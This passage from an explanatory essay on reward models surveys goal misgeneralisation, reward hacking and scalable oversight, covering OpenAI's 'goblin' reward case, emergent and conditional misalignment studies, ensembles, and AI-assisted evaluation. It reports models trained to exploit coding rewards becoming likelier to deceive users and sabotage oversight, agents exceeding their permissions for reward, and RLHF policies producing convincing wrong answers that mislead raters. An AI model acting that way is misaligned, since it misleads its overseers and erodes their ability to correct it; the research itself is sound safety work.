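The penalties work only for patterns that the second model detects. The "Okay" habit grew just as fast with penalties as without them until one explicitly covered it. The reward models didn't explicitly score the reasoning that the policies wrote before their answers, but habits that training had rewarded in the answers spread there too.

### A personality reward and the goblins

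OpenAI found a similar spread in its own products. The company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with complaints that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. During the investigation, a safety researcher who had seen several mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

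The cause became clearer after GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures increased again. The "Nerdy" personality, one of the options ChatGPT users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as everything else. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it favoured the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

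This reward had the legitimate aim of making the model playful, and creature metaphors were a proxy for playfulness. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from a network fitted to human comparisons or from a language model that followed written instructions. The evidence therefore shows that the reward was wrong, but not whether feedback or generalisation caused the error.

The policy link also failed. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions also rose without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions went from 1% to 10% of answers with the instructions, they might go from 0.01% to only 0.1% without them. This spread to a condition where the reward did not apply resembles goal misgeneralisation, although an odd choice of words is hardly a goal, and the reward was already flawed where it did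 apply. OpenAI infers the transfer from the two rates rising together. A training run without the Nerdy reward would have tested it more directly.

The habit also outlasted its cause. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy option. Its supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples of both words, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. According to OpenAI, reusing a model's outputs as training examples can create a loop in which a rewarded habit appears in more outputs and models then learn it directly from those outputs. Correcting a reward model does not remove examples of the habit already in the training data. As a stopgap, OpenAI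 instructed the model in Codex to avoid mentioning the creatures.

### Does the policy want the reward itself?

In all these cases, the policy could have learned the behaviour that earned high scores, or it could have learned to pursue high scores for their own sake, like the hypothetical programmer whose goal is to get people to click "merge". These possibilities are hard to distinguish while the reward stays the same, because both produce the rewarded behaviour. They lead to different behaviour when the policy learns that the grader now rewards something else.

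On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a test based on this difference. Researchers train a model to believe something about its grader, for instance that the grader prefers one way of writing loops in code. If the model then writes loops that way, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that the user would like the same style, or the training may just have brought the style to mind. The researchers therefore make the grader's preference conflict with that of the user or OpenAI's leadership and observe which one the model follows.

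A test like this could show a fault in the link from reward model to policy even when every score in training was correct. The test depends on the model accepting the planted belief. A model that sides with an invented grader in an experiment also might not do so in ordinary use.

### Failures of programmed and prompted graders

Many developers now train language models with graders that don't learn from human preferences. A program may check whether code passes its tests, or a language model may score answers according to written instructions. Failures with these graders help show how far a rewarded fault can spread, but they aren't evidence against learned rewards.

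In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini using another language model as the grader. They instructed the grader to reward insecure code or inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance. They then asked o3-mini unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In many of these experiments, some of its answers now showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A version of o3-mini without safety training changed more than the ordinary one.

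A more realistic fault had a narrower effect. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o and o3-mini to exploit the rewards of real coding tasks. Neither model gave any malicious answers on the main test, but other tests showed that both had become more likely to deceive users about their tools and to sabotage oversight. GPT-4o also invented more facts about events it couldn't know about.

Programmed rewards, like learned ones, can teach a model to break rules. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) built tasks that a model could complete within its permissions but that gave more reward if it exceeded them. The violations sometimes became frequent even when such tasks were a minority of the training data, and they carried over to new tasks. Adding safety feedback that a program could check led to safer behaviour, which also carried over to new tasks and to changes in the model's permissions. Better feedback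 can therefore help whether the reward is programmed or learned.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code until it gave malicious answers, then trained it on 200 harmless examples, which brought their measure of misalignment back to zero. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation would lead us to expect such a quick correction, since the model could still behave well. However, the measure used only 44 ordinary chat prompts, so repair may be harder than this result suggests.

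A model can do well on such prompts and still give misaligned answers to others. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4.1 was trained on about 5,000 examples of bad security advice, each with an explanation that the advice was for teaching purposes. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the same questions came with a similar educational framing, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, rising to 29.8% for one question. The problem disappeared when the training examples were answers that GPT-4.1 had written itself. The experiment involved no reward, so it is relevant to how developers should test a repair but not to what reward models cause.

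The same caution applies when developers train a model on chat and then let it act as an agent that uses tools. *ClawSafety* (2026) hypothesises that safety in chat does not fully carry over to agents. It cites a study by Plaut in which the effects of safety training on agents survived later training for helpfulness, though the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differed from the one in chat. Neither the hypothesis nor Plaut's mixed result shows that reward modelling on chat fails for agents.

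There is still good reason to expect trouble when a policy moves from chat to agentic tasks. Suppose people compare only chat answers, and the policy learns to refuse harmful requests for advice. A goal of avoiding harm and a goal of sounding harmless in conversation would earn the same reward. The two goals would lead to different actions once the policy could delete files or send emails, and the reward model has not been trained on comparisons of such actions. If the reward model gave a harmful action a high score, it would need training on comparisons from agentic tasks. If it gave the action a low score, the policy would need further training on those tasks with the existing reward model.

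## Can fresh feedback and uncertainty estimates keep a reward model reliable?

Developers can retrain a reward model on feedback about the policy's current behaviour, ask more informative questions, or train several reward models and distrust the scores on which they differ. Each approach has reduced errors in experiments. But retraining corrects a mistake only after the policy has made it, developers can ask informative questions only if they have suitable situations to ask about, and several reward models can agree on a wrong score.

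### Retraining on the policy's latest behaviour

In the Atari experiments, comparisons of the agents' latest behaviour corrected reward models that the agents had begun to exploit. But these corrections come late, because people can judge only what the policy has already done. Suppose a policy writes a million answers between rounds of feedback, and people compare 1,000 of them. A flaw that affects one answer in 10,000 will appear about 100 times, and there is a 90% chance that the raters see none of them. If training spreads the flaw to 1% of answers, the raters will see about ten examples, but the policy will have produced 10,000. These flawed answers do little harm in a simulator, where nobody acts on them.

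Some mistakes also make later learning slow or impossible. Shah and colleagues built a grid world where an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. The agent learned continually, and the world was never reset. At first the agent chopped so rarely that there were usually ten trees. As it got better at chopping, it felled every tree in most copies of the world and then earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to leave trees standing when they were scarce, and the number recovered to between six and nine. When the researchers stopped trees from growing back once all were gone, the agent still felled them all and could never recover. The agent received exact rewards throughout, so poor feedback didn't cause the delay.

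Repeated feedback is also limited to the situations that the policy meets. In CoinRun, fresh clips would help only once the coin had moved.

Baldo and colleagues' evolving penalties (2026) apply repeated feedback to language models, with another model instead of a person inspecting the policy's latest answers. These penalties also worked only after a habit, such as beginning replies with "Okay", had spread.

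Fresh feedback is also expensive. As Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) point out in *WARM*, people must keep labelling and developers must keep paying for retraining. More rounds of feedback don't guarantee success either. In a preliminary test by Tien and colleagues, the robots behaved badly even after 50 rounds.

### Choosing the most informative comparisons

If people can answer only a few hundred questions, the choice of questions matters. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) studied this choice in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, for reward models that might assign reward to a feature that only accompanied the real goal in training. They built a benchmark called Confusing Minigrid, with six tasks in small grid worlds.

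In three of the tasks, the agent must reach a goal square while carrying a glass of water that it can observe. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. On runs where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success, but the agent can make the water still by stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal is usually in one place or has one colour during training. For example, most of the keys the agent must fetch in training are yellow, but at test time they can be any colour. The misleading pattern holds in 90% of training levels.

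The researchers collected runs from a nearly random policy, a half-trained one and an expert. They limited low-scoring runs to 10% of the data, because people avoid serious failures in practice, so records of them are scarce. Their algorithm, IMPEC, then selects runs and sorts them from best to worst.

To choose a run, IMPEC estimates how much its place in the ranking would reveal about the reward model. The reward model is a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a range of plausible values for each weight instead of one. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $T$ the runs sorted so far and $\psi$ the new run's place among them. The algorithm picks the run with the largest information gain,

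$$I = H(\theta \mid T) - H(\theta \mid \psi, T),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. In CoinRun, suppose a coin reward and a wall reward are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. Comparing two clips from the original levels gains nothing, because both rewards predict the same answer. Comparing a coin in mid-level with a wall without a coin gains about 0.71 bits, if raters answer as the true reward predicts 95% of the time.

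In IMPEC, people then compare the chosen run with runs already in the chain until its place is clear. Runs that people consider equally good share a place. Because the chain is in order, the new run's place shows how it compares with all the others. With 30 runs in the chain, about five answers are enough to place another run, and they yield 30 comparisons for training. The partly trained reward model's rough estimate of where the run belongs can save some questions.

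On four of the tasks, each method could use 300 questions. Ordinary training used them all on randomly chosen pairs, while IMPEC used half on random pairs and half on sorting. On the two harder tasks, the doors and the moving goal with lava, each method could use 600 questions, and IMPEC used 200 of them for sorting. The researchers then trained a policy on each learned reward. The table shows the average true return over five random seeds. The p-value is the probability of an advantage at least this large for IMPEC if it were no better than ordinary training.

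| Task | Misleading feature | Ordinary training | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | Still water | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | Still water | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Still water | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava with a moving goal | Goal's usual place | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetching a key | Yellow | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Going to a door | Upper wall | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

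IMPEC doubled the return on both lava tasks but made no real difference on the door task, where every method did poorly. Chen and colleagues call their statistical evidence "not particularly strong". Even the p-value of 0.01 is weaker evidence than it looks, because six tests of a useless method would have about a 6% chance of producing at least one p-value that low.

The averages combine training runs in which the reward model learned the intended goal with others in which it learned the misleading feature and the policy failed. On the lava task, the standard deviation between seeds was 12.83 with ordinary training and 1.97 with IMPEC. In a further test with 25 seeds, 6 policies failed with ordinary training and 2 with IMPEC. Choosing informative runs without sorting them did not help, as 6 policies still failed. Sorting randomly chosen runs gave 4 failures. These differences could be due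 to chance (p = 0.08 for the full method).

On the lava task, ordinary training needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC, five times as many as IMPEC used. IMPEC can therefore save a lot of labelling when people answer reliably. The researchers kept errors in the answers rare and warn that the method may be sensitive to them. If someone wrongly ranks the best run below the middle one in a chain of 30, the algorithm will infer that about 15 other runs are also better than it.

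IMPEC is also limited to queries about existing runs. If all of those runs fit both goals, as in CoinRun's original levels, selecting or sorting them cannot distinguish between the goals.

### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

Leike and colleagues suggested generating hypothetical situations for people to judge. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, turned this idea into an algorithm called ReQueST. An agent first explores at random, and a generative model learns from this what states look like and how actions change them. The algorithm then uses the model to invent short sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A group of reward models trains on the labels, and the process repeats. Each round includes four kinds of behaviour:

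- behaviour on which the reward models disagree most
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which may reveal something they overrate
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of danger
- behaviour as different as possible from anything the person has already labelled

To keep the sequences believable, the algorithm searches for a sequence $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

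where $J$ measures, say, disagreement, $p$ is the probability of the sequence under the generative model, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts.

One test was a navigation task on a square map with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. In training the agent started at the lower left, so it rarely went near the trap. At test time it started at the upper right and had to get around the trap. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap.

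For comparison, the researchers trained a reward model with ordinary repeated feedback, in which a person labelled the current agent's behaviour in the training environment. This model recognised no unsafe states and wrongly learned that moving up and to the right past the goal was good. The deployed agent ended up in the trap 75% of the time. This supports the point about CoinRun that fresh feedback from old situations doesn't prepare a reward model for new ones.

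Reddy and colleagues designed the navigation task to favour ReQueST, as a check in which unrealistic questions ($\lambda = 0$) should work and fully realistic ones should fail. In a car-racing game, fully realistic questions worked best, so developers would have to find out how realistic the questions should be for each task. Simulated users who always knew the right label answered all the questions, but a real person might not understand an unrealistic image.

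Much of the benefit came from being able to ask about any part of the map. The reward model also learned about the trap when positions were chosen at random from the whole map, but it needed more questions. In car racing, by contrast, the four kinds of question clearly worked better than random ones.

The random exploration used to train the generative model may itself enter dangerous states. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead, and point out that one generative model can serve many tasks. But a model trained only on CoinRun's original levels may never generate a level with the coin in the middle. In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers trained the generative model on all ten digits, including the five missing from the labelled training examples, so the test did not show whether the model could generate something it had not been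 trained on.

The agents in the navigation and racing tests choose actions by planning with the reward model, so they have no separately trained policy that could keep an old proxy goal. If they did, that policy would need to be corrected as well as the reward model.

### What disagreement between reward models reveals

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same purpose, usually on the same data but with different random seeds. If they give an answer very different scores, at least one of them must be wrong about it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_k$. A policy can train on their mean $\bar r$, on the lowest score, or on the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

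$$\bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\hat r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

Here is an invented example with three reward models and $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Answer | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Off-topic | 2 | 14 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 | −5.3 |
| Padded | 2 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8.7 |

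Model 1 scores the off-topic answer far too high and would select it if used alone. The mean still ranks that answer above the clear one, because one large error can outweigh two sensible scores. The lowest score and the penalty both rank it below the clear one. But all three methods select the padded answer, because the models overrate it by similar amounts and their scores for it vary no more than their scores for the clear answer.

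Reward models are likely to share errors when the data favour the wrong feature. In the two-feature calculation for CoinRun, the order of the examples made no difference, so five reward models trained that way would all favour the wall.

### Ensembles in language models

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five small reward models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement between raters. With best-of-n, neither using the lowest score nor penalising disagreement led to over-optimisation, even when the system chose from 12,500 answers. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Using the mean score led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

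Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where both cautious methods reduced it but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, preventing it took a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the gold score. Four or five reward models were enough, and the benefit remained with larger reward models or more data.

These results are probably a best case for ensembles, because reversed labels are random errors that models trained with different seeds may respond to differently. The study also never retrained its reward models during optimisation, so it doesn't show how much an ensemble would add to fresh feedback.

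Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preferences from human raters and found clearer limits. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and turned each into five reward models, giving 25 for each task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Their disagreement grew as a policy was trained to maximise the reward from one of them.

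They then built ensembles of five reward models for summarising online posts. When a single reward model selected the summary in best-of-n, a larger reward model scored it higher than one from the starting policy in 85.3% of cases. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. The extra variety helped, but pretraining several models takes far more compute than fine-tuning one model several times.

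Scores from different reward models can also be hard to combine. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between scores, so one reward model's scores may all be about 100 points higher than another's. The lowest score will then always come from the lower-scoring model, even if the other has marked a response down for a flaw. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small training penalty that kept the sum of the scores for each pair of responses close to zero.

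Even the ensembles with separate pretraining shared some errors. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Another policy, trained to write factually consistent summaries, made them shorter and left out numbers. The individual reward models encouraged these changes, so combining the models didn't help.

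According to Eisenstein and colleagues, this happens because the members of an ensemble tend to disagree enough about borderline cases similar to their training data, but too little about cases far from it, where they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This is a serious weakness in a remedy for goal misgeneralisation, because the new situations may be far from the training data.

*HARVE* (2026) shows that severe errors are still common in individual reward models. It tested eight models on pairs of answers, one sound and one exploiting a known weakness, and found severe failures on some of the 13 types of weakness across 1,203 pairs. If the models in an ensemble fail on different types, the errors will show up as disagreement, but if they fail on the same type, the ensemble won't detect it. Developers who want a reliable ensemble therefore need to check whether its models make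 the same mistakes, as well as how often each one is wrong.

### Cheaper ensembles and averaged weights

Running five reward models takes about five times as much computation as running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead gave one network three output layers, each producing its own score. This reduced over-optimisation about as much as three separate reward models did, and it needed one pass through the training data instead of three for each model. But the three scores depend on the same internal representation, so if that representation leaves out the coin, for example, none of the scores can reflect it. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews such methods and cites evidence that small separate adjustments to a shared network protect better against reward hacking than separate output layers do.

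In WARM, a method from Ramé and colleagues, developers fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained network, with different settings and data orders, and then average the models' weights instead of their scores. The result is a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense, but the shared pretraining keeps these models similar enough that a mixture of two is at least as accurate as the two are on average.

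In summarisation, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to an automated judge. WARM was also less affected by wrong labels than score averaging was. The researchers attribute this to each model memorising wrong labels differently, so that averaging the weights keeps mainly what the models have in common. If all the models have learned to give padded answers higher scores, averaging keeps that flaw too. Averaging more models delayed the collapse in true reward but did not prevent it.

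WARM needs models that share the same pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such models vary less than models pretrained separately. It also produces only one score, so developers can't measure disagreement unless they keep the original models and run them too. WARM is therefore better suited to stabilising training than to deciding when to ask a person.

### When to ask a person

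A cautious score can't identify which goal people want. Suppose two reward models are trained on CoinRun's original levels, and one learns to reward the coin while the other learns to reward the wall. When the coin is away from the wall, the first model gives 10 for taking the coin and 0 for reaching the wall without it, and the second does the reverse. The lowest score is 0 for both outcomes, and the penalised mean is also the same for both. Neither method gives the policy an incentive to prefer the coin until someone indicates which goal is intended, as a person did with a single choice in the experiment by Armstrong and colleagues.

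Shah and colleagues object that a system which acts only when its reward models unanimously approve may be too cautious to be useful. Suppose each reward model wrongly rejects 5% of acceptable actions, independently of the others. A system with one reward model then interrupts people for 5% of those actions, a system with five for about 23%, and a system with 20 for about 64%. Adding reward models makes it likelier that at least one has learned the intended goal, but it also lets any mistaken model block an acceptable action. Shared errors would reduce interruptions, but only because the reward models would then also miss the same dangers.

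Developers can limit questions to cases where the reward models disagree by more than some threshold, or to actions that would be hard to undo. A higher threshold saves people's time but misses more errors on which the models differ only slightly, and no threshold will catch an error that all the models share.

Reddy and colleagues' questions about the highest-scoring behaviour can catch such errors because they don't depend on disagreement between the models. In the three-model example, the padded answer ranks first however the scores are combined, so a person would be shown it first. One honest label would reveal the mistake, and in a simulator or a text-only test this would happen before the answer could harm anyone. Developers would still need to repeat the check after retraining, since another overrated answer may take its place. The check also depends on the person recognising that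 the answer is bad, which is harder when it is a long proof or a large change to a program.

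## Can AI-assisted evaluation capture intent that people cannot judge directly?

A reward model learns which answers raters approve of, and on hard tasks raters approve of some wrong ones. A policy can then get as much reward for a convincing mistake as for a correct answer. AI systems can help raters by pointing out flaws, gathering evidence or doing some of the judging themselves. In several experiments this made judgements more accurate, but some kinds of help made people trust wrong answers more. Better judgements also can't expose a policy that behaves perfectly throughout training for the wrong reasons.

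### When wrong answers become more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a language model's mistakes harder to spot. They used models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could compare what raters approved with what was right.

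For the questions, they trained policies with two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and one to general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their raters, who mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The raters then had three minutes per question and ten per program to judge answers from before and after training.

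| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The policies' answers were hardly more correct after training. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance. They used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become careless. The trained policies invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the raters wrote.

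Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models for the question task never received the passage, so these models could reward arguments only for sounding right. The policy received only the opening of each passage, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Neither limitation appears in the original paper. Its researchers replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation.

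When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original effect to the missing text, but the change of model or prompt must have mattered too. When they kept the newer model and cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and had no human raters, so the effect on people is untested under the corrected conditions.

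The original figures are therefore a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, and better evidence of what happens when the source of reward cannot check the facts. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers separate evidence of the same tension. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common in a test about marketplace advice.

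### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for tasks that people can't judge unaided. Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. A user would have to read every draft to compare them, which is far too slow for training. With recursive reward modelling, the user would proceed as follows:

1. The user trains assistants on narrower jobs, such as summarising a plot, checking grammar, describing how characters develop and assessing the flow of the prose. The user can judge this work directly, so ordinary reward modelling is enough.
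2. The novel-writing agent produces drafts, and the assistants report on them.
3. The user judges the drafts with the help of these reports. A reward model learns from the judgements, and the agent trains on its scores.
4. The trained agent can then help the user judge work on a still harder task.

Each assistant's job has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate. Together, the jobs must cover everything the user cares about. For example, if no assistant checks whether a novel's plot contradicts itself, the agent writing the novel isn't rewarded for keeping the plot consistent. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of checks and another look for gaps in the list.

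As the tasks get harder, agents trained earlier do a larger share of the evaluation and the user does less. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate in this process. Suppose the plot assistant overlooks contradictions that span several chapters. The novel-writing agent would not be penalised for writing them, and might later overlook them when helping to judge another agent's work. If each stage instead corrected most of the errors it inherited, an argument like mathematical induction would apply, in which the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent helps to train an aligned successor. Ensembles or agents trained to look for mistakes might provide that correction, but errors that the agents share would limit both methods.

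If each stage of a five-stage chain works 95% of the time and any failure spoils the result, the whole chain works only 77% of the time. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimated success rates for a similar chain, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. It used four games and measured general capability on a scale like chess ratings. With a gap of 400 points between the overseer and the stronger model, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a wargame. The rates were lower still for stronger systems. These estimates come from curves fitted to game results, not from training a series of agents, so they are only indirect evidence about recursive reward modelling, but they suggest that success depends heavily on the task.

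### Which kinds of help work

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an encouraging early test of assisted judgement, in which people who could chat with an unreliable language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model did alone. But this doesn't show that people had learned to spot the model's mistakes, since they could have done as well by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest.

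In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found some support for this explanation. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. If people had succeeded mainly by questioning the model closely, longer conversations should have helped. The strategy of trusting the model on everything else also becomes less useful as models improve, because people know fewer things that the models don't.

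Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, telling participants that the model was usually but not always right. In the first, half of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the second, participants researched the model's answers online, and half also received research guidance from the model. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the model's answers even when those were wrong. Both experiments used a 2023 version of GPT-4. A newer model might give better guidance but might also argue more persuasively for wrong answers.

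In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had more success by dividing the work between people and an AI. They asked both to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly, while the majority verdict of the human raters was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

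The researchers then gave raters different kinds of help with these sentences. Showing only search results and quoted evidence worked best, bringing overall accuracy to 91.3%. When raters also saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. As they gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping, and the kinds of help that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful. Developers would therefore need to keep testing their raters, since help that works at first may later make the feedback worse.

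### Critics of answers and critics of critics

Another way to help a judge is to have someone else look for flaws. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than judging an answer, and whether judging a critique of critiques is easier still. They gave people multiple-choice questions. Some answered directly, others answered after reading two people's solutions, and others after also reading two critiques of those solutions.

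On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques, and a further level brought it to 94%. People at later levels had more material to work from, so the researchers compared these results with majority votes that took about the same total effort. A vote among direct answers reached 82%, nine points below critiques of critiques. On civil service questions the advantage was much smaller, 86% against 84%.

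The results were weaker when the solutions and critiques came from AI models. With the larger of two models, people's accuracy on harder mathematics rose from 44% unaided to 69% with the model's solutions and 70% with its critiques, but fell to 66% at the next level. Accuracy also fell at that level with the smaller model, in both mathematics and English. These drops of 2 to 5 percentage points are too small to show that errors accumulate, but they give no reason to expect that adding levels will keep making evaluation easier.

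*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics in a setting closer to reward modelling. A strong AI model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In some runs, another copy of the strong model acted as critic and said whether it agreed. A weaker model then labelled the solution right or wrong, and this label could serve as a reward.

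The critic improved the labels for three of the five pairs of models. The gains were 14 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, although one fell to 7 with a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. This is especially useful in training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the policy for it, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

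For the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference. It was hardly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. A critic therefore seems to help when it supplies information that the judge lacks but can verify. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs, so they present this as a hypothesis. They didn't train a policy on the labels, and they chose tasks with known answers so that they could score the judge. A judge can verify much less about a novel or a business plan.

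### Reward models that write out their reasoning

A reasoning reward model writes an evaluation before it gives a score or verdict. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that works this way. They trained it to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web for evidence, quote what it found, explain whether the evidence supported each claim, and rate the sentence. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common rating, and used the share of runs that gave that rating as its confidence.

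Developers can train such a model on examples of good evaluations, or reward it when its verdicts match known labels. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) argues that a general-purpose reward model should handle many kinds of input, score accurately across subjects and give better scores when it uses more computation. The paper finds that earlier work on training methods paid little attention to the last aim, and that extra computation improved the resulting models' scores only marginally.

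Repeating an evaluation and taking the majority verdict helps only when the model is usually right. Suppose it judges an answer correctly 70% of the time and its errors are independent. A majority of five evaluations is then correct 84% of the time. But if a convincing mistake lowers the model's accuracy to 40%, the majority is correct only 32% of the time. More computation then makes the evaluation less accurate and strengthens the policy's incentive to repeat the mistake.

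Written reasoning also lets people spot problems that a score alone would hide, such as a grader rewarding an answer for its tone. However, a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the grader used the reasons it gives, and raters in Jain and colleagues' study became less discerning when they saw the AI's explanations together with its verdicts.

### Written principles and rubrics

Designers can also write down what a good answer should contain. A rubric lists separate criteria, usually for a particular prompt, and a language model checks whether an answer meets each one. If $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 when answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

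$$r(x,y) = \sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y),$$

where the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 0.5 for mentioning a possible heart attack, 0.3 for advising the person to call an ambulance and 0.2 for plain language. A clear answer that mentions the heart attack but not the ambulance scores 0.7. As *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out, checking an answer against a known solution is the special case with a single criterion.

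The grader can be an existing language model, so this method may need no new comparisons. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, reports that researchers got better results by combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for questions with known answers than by using either alone. Rubrics can also penalise faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, which a check of the final answer alone would miss.

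The main attraction of AI-assisted evaluation for goal misgeneralisation is that a written instruction can distinguish goals that the training data don't. Comparisons from CoinRun's original levels fit a reward for taking the coin and a reward for reaching the wall equally well. The instruction "reward the player only for taking the coin" fits only the first, and it still applies when the coin moves, without anyone labelling a new level. However, the grader must recognise what happened, and GPT-4 as judge in the maze often misjudged whether the mouse had reached the cheese. The policy must also train in the new levels.

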